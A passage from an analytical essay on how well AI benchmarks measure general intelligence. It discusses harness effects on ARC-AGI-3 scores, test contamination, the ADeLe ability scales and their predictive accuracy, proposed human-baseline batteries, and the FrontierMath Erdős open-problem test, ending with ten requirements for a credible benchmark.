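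OpenAI reran the test with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. OpenAI's own run with the official harness had given 13.3%, so the two settings nearly tripled the score. ARC Prize's figure was lower still, at 7.8%, which may be due to the choice of games, since OpenAI presumably had to use the public ones. If so, the 38.3% is not directly comparable with ARC Prize's 7.8% or with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%.

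In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them and their cost, but he concedes that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, using the company's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

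| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves.

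ARC Prize's testing policy says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter result seems more relevant to forecasting what AI can do, because people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and OpenAI's customers can use the same memory features for other work. But if a harness contained strategies for the games, part of the score would come from the work of the people who wrote it. General memory features will be harder to distinguish from game-specific help if a company tunes them on games like these.

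### What a high score leaves open

Cognizant, a technology services company, reports that a model with only 75 million parameters solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training the model from scratch on ARC data and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model can only solve ARC puzzles, but its score matches o3's first result on the semi-private puzzles. The semi-private puzzles are harder than the public ones, however, and the 76% figure is the company's own.

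By Chollet's formula, the small model might count as intelligent, since it learned from very little data. But its designers built in knowledge about the puzzles, such as the two-dimensional layout of the grid, and it can do only a tiny range of tasks. Its skill also transferred poorly to ARC-AGI-2, where it scored about 17%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small specialized model, which fell from 44% on ARC-AGI-1 to 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5, by contrast, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

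Solving some ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't even require a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program without one solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time each, far more than the leading chatbots solved when the test came out.

Large models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Gemini had evidently learned from ARC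 material, but the test does not show how much this raised its score.

ARC Prize tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games different from the public ones. But companies could still train on similar games once the format was public, and Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way, which Ning thinks is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

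Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed there were broader gains but said they were far smaller. Results from more kinds of unfamiliar games would help settle how much of the improvement was general.

Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can work out a short, unfamiliar game in few moves. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most skills people learn at work take longer than 20 minutes to learn, and many involve language and other people, which ARC-AGI-3 excludes by design.

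### What a low score leaves open

In 2025 people often cited low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as an argument against short timelines. In December 2024 Chollet had correctly predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the new test, even with a lot of computing power. He also predicted that a smart person could score over 95% without training. Many sceptics went further and concluded from such results that AGI would need a fundamentally different kind of AI and was therefore still far away. About 16 months after the score of 3%, the best result was 95%.

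Sceptics may be partly right to reply that developers trained their models for the test. A low score from a model not trained for the test is better evidence about its ability to adapt than a high score from one that was. But the low score is evidence about one model, and a date for AGI also depends on how fast models are improving.

ARC-AGI-3 repeated the pattern more quickly. The best official score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July, 30.2% later that month and 62.7% on 3 September. Much of the improvement came while the score was still very low. Going from 0.5% to 7.8% multiplied the odds by 17, and going from 7.8% to 62.7% multiplied them by 20, so the two steps are similar in size on the logistic scale used earlier for benchmark scores. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency, not the share of correct answers.

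The squared ratio also makes low scores easy to misread. Alberto took 7.8% to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one in ten games, but a model that finished every game with 3.6 times as many actions as the human reference would get the same score. GPT-5.6 Sol did fail to finish many levels, but readers cannot tell that from the score alone. Alberto also noted that GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, had scored only 0.43%, and that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. It was saturated in September, with the Provider Adapter harness.

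A low score also doesn't show which ability is missing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception, not planning, because a model has to make sense of a grid of numbers where a person sees a picture. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could read the same grids well enough to score 97.1% on the game TR87 with the right harness. That result is good evidence for one game, but the harness also let the model process the grids with code, which may have made up for poor perception. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a large part of the problem was memory, and two settings fixed much of it.

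When the test came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, 2026 brought a good deal of progress, though some of the improvement may have come from practice and better memory settings.

The ARC Prize Foundation is preparing a fourth version. In April, onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported that the foundation was recruiting someone to lead it, and Case and Danger describe its subject as "open-ended innovation". ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year, though its testing policy so far covers only the first three. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will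 probably be low whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

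## What would make a benchmark a credible measure of general intelligence

The first scores on a test designed to be hard for AI can't help anyone estimate when AGI will arrive. A more credible benchmark would have to avoid the problems described so far, such as leaked answers, faulty questions and tasks too narrow to generalise from.

### Ten requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Cost |
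|---|---|---|
| A stated construct (the ability the score is evidence for) | A mathematics score passes for evidence of general reasoning | Narrower claims that attract less attention |
| Broad sampling of tasks from a stated range | A model does well only because the test covers its strengths | Many tasks, some slow and expensive to write |
| Novelty | Memory or practice passes for the ability to learn | Constant work on new items |
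| Controlled access to items | Answers leak into training data | Outsiders cannot easily check the items |
| Verified answers | Correct solutions fail, or wrong ones pass | Expert time, and a bias towards tasks that are easy to mark |
| A described human baseline | "Human level" means whichever group suits the claim | Paying many people to take the same test |
| Headroom | The best models bunch together near the ceiling | Low early scores, which people misread |
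| Reported uncertainty | Luck on a few items looks like progress | More items and repeated runs |
| A fixed harness and budget | Better software or more spending passes for a better model | Scores may understate what a model can do with other tools |
| Successful prediction outside the test | A high score has no bearing on other tasks | A second set of tasks to check the predictions |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that testers should state the construct, because a score supports a conclusion only under conditions that the tester has to specify. Suppose a test of medical knowledge accepts answers only in JSON, a strict data format. A model that knows medicine but misplaces a bracket will fail. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, recommend a separate baseline for such side skills. The tester could give the model the correct answers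 and ask it only to put them into JSON.

Testers can check predictions in more than one way. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a structural test, which removes the general rise in scores over time and checks whether the new benchmark still measures something separate from the general factor. A predictive test checks whether results on related benchmarks help to predict the new one better than a single intelligence index does. A benchmark can pass one test and fail the other, so its makers should say which it passed. If no existing benchmark covers the ability, they need outside evidence, such as results from paid work.

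### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method designed for prediction. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each item also has a separate figure for the chance that a guess would be wrong.

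Each task is rated on how much it demands of each ability, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. In one well-known psychology task, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. The task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o did the rating, using written rubrics with three examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their final ratings (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

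The researchers then tested 15 language models on the items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they grouped the items by level and left out any that demanded more on another scale. This makes a model less likely to fail a science question because of the arithmetic in it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon. They repeated this for all 18 scales to produce the model's ability profile.

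An ability estimated from a model's success rate at each difficulty level should not depend on how many hard items a test contains, as a percentage score does. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 items used for that estimate. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

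The scale for length also separates difficulty from quantity. A model will get ten additions all right less often than it gets one right, because errors accumulate, but the ten require no more mathematical ability.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

A model with an ability of 2 in understanding other minds will probably fail an item that demands 4. To make such predictions precise, Zhou and colleagues trained, for each model, a small statistical program that turns an item's ratings into a probability of success. They compared it with two programs that work from the question's text.

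The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the language model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Basis of the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
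|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, reduced to an average of its words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

ADeLe had no advantage over the Llama program on familiar tasks, but its predictions worsened less on unfamiliar ones. They were still clearly worse on unseen benchmarks, especially for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, for which the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of items and a shortage of very hard ones. If they are right, better items should improve the predictions, but this may not hold for models much stronger than o1.

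Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models including GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, a different measure, and it applies to new items from familiar tasks. The two measures can differ widely. Since o1 answered 84% of all the items correctly, someone who always predicted that it would succeed would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

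For an AGI forecast, the average success rate on a new kind of work matters more than which items a model fails. On unseen benchmarks, ADeLe's probabilities differed from actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama program. That is a good result, although the errors on single benchmarks could have been larger. All the items were text questions, so the result doesn't show whether ADeLe can predict success on jobs that last weeks.

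### What ADeLe found in existing benchmarks

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. A good test of an ability has items at a wide range of levels on that ability's scale and makes few demands on other abilities. Most of the 20 benchmarks had no items that required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A set of civil service exam questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also required many other abilities.

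In a later essay, the ADeLe Team gave 14 benchmarks a validity score. SciBench, a science test, scored highest at 40%, followed by Omni-Math at 33% and ChemLLMBench at 25%. MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and a mathematics test each got 17%, and the other nine got 0%. The percentages match the number of abilities that a benchmark is claimed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it is claimed to measure, does measure, or both.

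This is a harsh standard. A mathematics test loses points if it also requires careful reading, even though reading is part of doing mathematics. A score of 0% means none of the claimed abilities passed the check, but a model may still need considerable skill to do well on the test.

The method also helps clarify the dispute over whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. Two researchers reporting these scores may seem to disagree about the model when their tests differ only in difficulty.

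### Batteries modelled on human abilities

Other researchers start from a list of human abilities, as in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a different list. Its eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

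The proposed test would have several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty, and an independent organisation would check both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would take the same test as the AI systems, with the same instructions and tools. Each system would then get a percentile rank for each of the ten faculties instead of a total score, along with an estimate of the uncertainty in each rank.

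This baseline is much better described than most, but it suits only some definitions of AGI. A system that beats the typical adult at reasoning may still be far below the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a 90th-percentile professional.

Requiring a system to beat the median person on every faculty also sets a standard that most people would not meet. If each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 among people, only about 9% of people would be above the median on all ten. With no correlation, about 0.1% would be. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one faculty shows significant weaknesses, but under either assumption the same would be true of more than nine people in ten.

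The main weakness is that much of the test does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them. The ADeLe Team objects that lists of abilities cannot predict performance well without scales for the demands of each task. The team has a rival project, but a test battery with no record of successful predictions does need to establish one. The team also reports that the initial choice of abilities matters less than testing how well those abilities predict results, so researchers may not have to agree on one list first.

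### Questions that are newer than the model

Testers can avoid leaked answers by writing questions after a model's training data ends. LiveBench works roughly this way. But the difficulty can change with each new set. Suppose one model scores 70% on the March questions and its successor scores 70% on the June questions. If the older model gets only 60% on the June set, the successor is better even though the published scores are equal. Testers therefore have to rerun old models on new questions.

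Practice can still help a model answer new questions, and those questions may measure the wrong thing. LiveBench's reasoning section appears to be one of the nine benchmarks with a validity score of 0%.

A forecasting test asks about events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a country's inflation will exceed 3% next June, so nobody can leak the answer. Testers usually score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

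Forecasting results are noisy. If every event has a true probability of 70%, a model that forecasts 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one that forecasts 60% has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. It takes about 320 independent questions for a gap this size to be significant at the usual 95% level, and questions about the same election or economy are not independent. Testers also have to wait for the outcomes, by which time the model may be out of date. A model with internet access could copy a betting market, so all models need access to the same sources. Even a good result shows only skill at forecasting, which is one part of general intelligence.

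### Unsolved problems

A test that uses unsolved mathematics problems can be scored without waiting for future events, and models can't copy a complete solution from the literature. AI companies had already announced solutions to several such problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that outsiders usually didn't know how many problems the companies had tried, how much they had spent or how much people had helped. In Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős test, every model gets one attempt at each of the same problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

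Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. On these scores alone, we can't be confident that Astra is better than the others. If Astra and an equally good model solved two problems between them, there would be a 25% chance that Astra solved both. But Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, which is better evidence that its successes were not luck.

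The score also depends on the budget. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software used an older model's prices and let Astra spend up to $572 per problem. Astra solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought the total to five solved problems, at a cost of more than $220,000.

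If a benchmark requires proofs that a computer can check, a low score may partly reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in that form. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, but the computer-checked version took 1.2 million lines of code. The First Proof project instead has human referees read ordinary proofs. This avoids translating proofs into code, but people must repeat the reviewing for every new model. In the project's second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions.

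A benchmark of unsolved problems also shrinks as the problems are solved. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in one release of proofs by OpenAI. Testers can exclude problems whose solutions appeared before a model's training data ended. But a future model could then be tested on only the 51 problems that everyone else had failed to solve, so its score would not be comparable with Astra's 3%.

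### Where the requirements conflict

Keeping a test secret prevents its answers from entering training data but makes faults harder to find. FrontierMath's mostly private problems contained many errors, while solutions to SWE-bench Verified's public tasks ended up in training data. One compromise is to let independent auditors see the whole test and publish a random part of it after each round. If outsiders found 5 faulty items among 50 published ones, they could estimate that between about 3% and 22% of the whole test was faulty.

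Novelty can make a test less relevant to real work. An accountant mostly applies familiar rules to new figures, so a test that excluded everything a model might have seen would leave out most of accountancy. Office work also relies heavily on language and learned symbols, which ARC-AGI-3 omits. Testers could include both novel and familiar tasks and report the scores separately, since employers may care more about knowledge and AGI forecasters more about learning.

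Testing many kinds of work is expensive. The official Erdős run cost roughly $20,000 for Astra alone, and it covered one kind of mathematics. A human baseline in which 100 adults each did 200 half-hour tasks would take 10,000 hours. Dropping items that make nearly the same demands saves money, and Zhou and colleagues got almost the same ability profiles from a much smaller set. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings to choose cheaper subsets of a test. Neither method can make up for kinds of work that the original test left out.

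### One test or a battery

The psychologist Edwin Boring thought no test could measure pure intelligence, because people can show intelligence only through some particular ability. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes him in a discussion of IQ tests. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to AI benchmarks as Raji and her co-authors did, and add that benchmark items may be easier or harder than the problems people actually have.

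A single index has the same limitation. Krakauer found that the general factor among five benchmarks was tied mainly to knowledge-based reasoning and more weakly to programming. *One Capability or Many?* reports that one index captures most of the differences between models, but the information it leaves out helps predict results on every benchmark.

A battery of tests does not have to include every task if its scores reliably predict performance on the tasks it leaves out. Researchers need to check that they do. Even IQ tests are useful only because researchers have checked what they predict.

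This seems the better view, because calling a system general makes a claim about tasks nobody has tested, and checking predictions is the most direct way to test that claim. But no battery has yet shown enough predictive power. ADeLe's AUROC fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on other text benchmarks, and most jobs differ from its items far more than those benchmarks do. Researchers would also have to repeat the check for new models, because their abilities may be related in different ways. Even a battery that predicts well would not by itself show that a model is close to AGI, since it may be correctly predicting that the model will fail.

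To test a benchmark convincingly, researchers would first publish predictions based on its scores. Employers in occupations not used to design the benchmark would then supply tasks, some lasting weeks, and independent judges would assess the results. If the predictions held, a high score would be good evidence of AGI in the sense of matching people across that range of work. It would still be weak evidence about work outside that range, such as physical jobs.

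The ratings below are judgements about how far three existing tests meet the ten requirements.

| Requirement | ADeLe | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated construct | Yes: 18 written scales | Yes: efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Yes: solving significant open problems |
| Broad sampling | Partly: 63 tasks, all text | No: short grid games | No: one mathematician's selection |
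| Novelty | No: items from existing benchmarks | Partly: new games, but a known format | Yes at launch; 17 problems since solved |
| Controlled access | No | Mostly: hidden games, some run on companies' computers | No: problems are public, and solutions can leak later |
| Verified answers | Partly: some faulty items and automated marking | Yes: the game records success | Yes: a program checks each proof |
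| Human baseline | No: people rated items but did not provide a comparison score | Partly: ten members of the public per game | No: nobody worked under the same limits |
| Headroom | Partly: few items above level 5 | Little: 99.9% with one harness, 62.7% with the other | Yes: 3% at launch |
| Reported uncertainty | Yes: includes checks of its probabilities | Partly: separate results by setting | Yes: standard errors |
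| Fixed harness and budget | Partly: one team ran all 15 models | Partly: one standard harness, but costs vary | Yes, apart from the pricing error for Astra |
| Prediction outside the test | Partly: other text benchmarks, not jobs | Weak: smaller gains on another set of games | Not yet tested |
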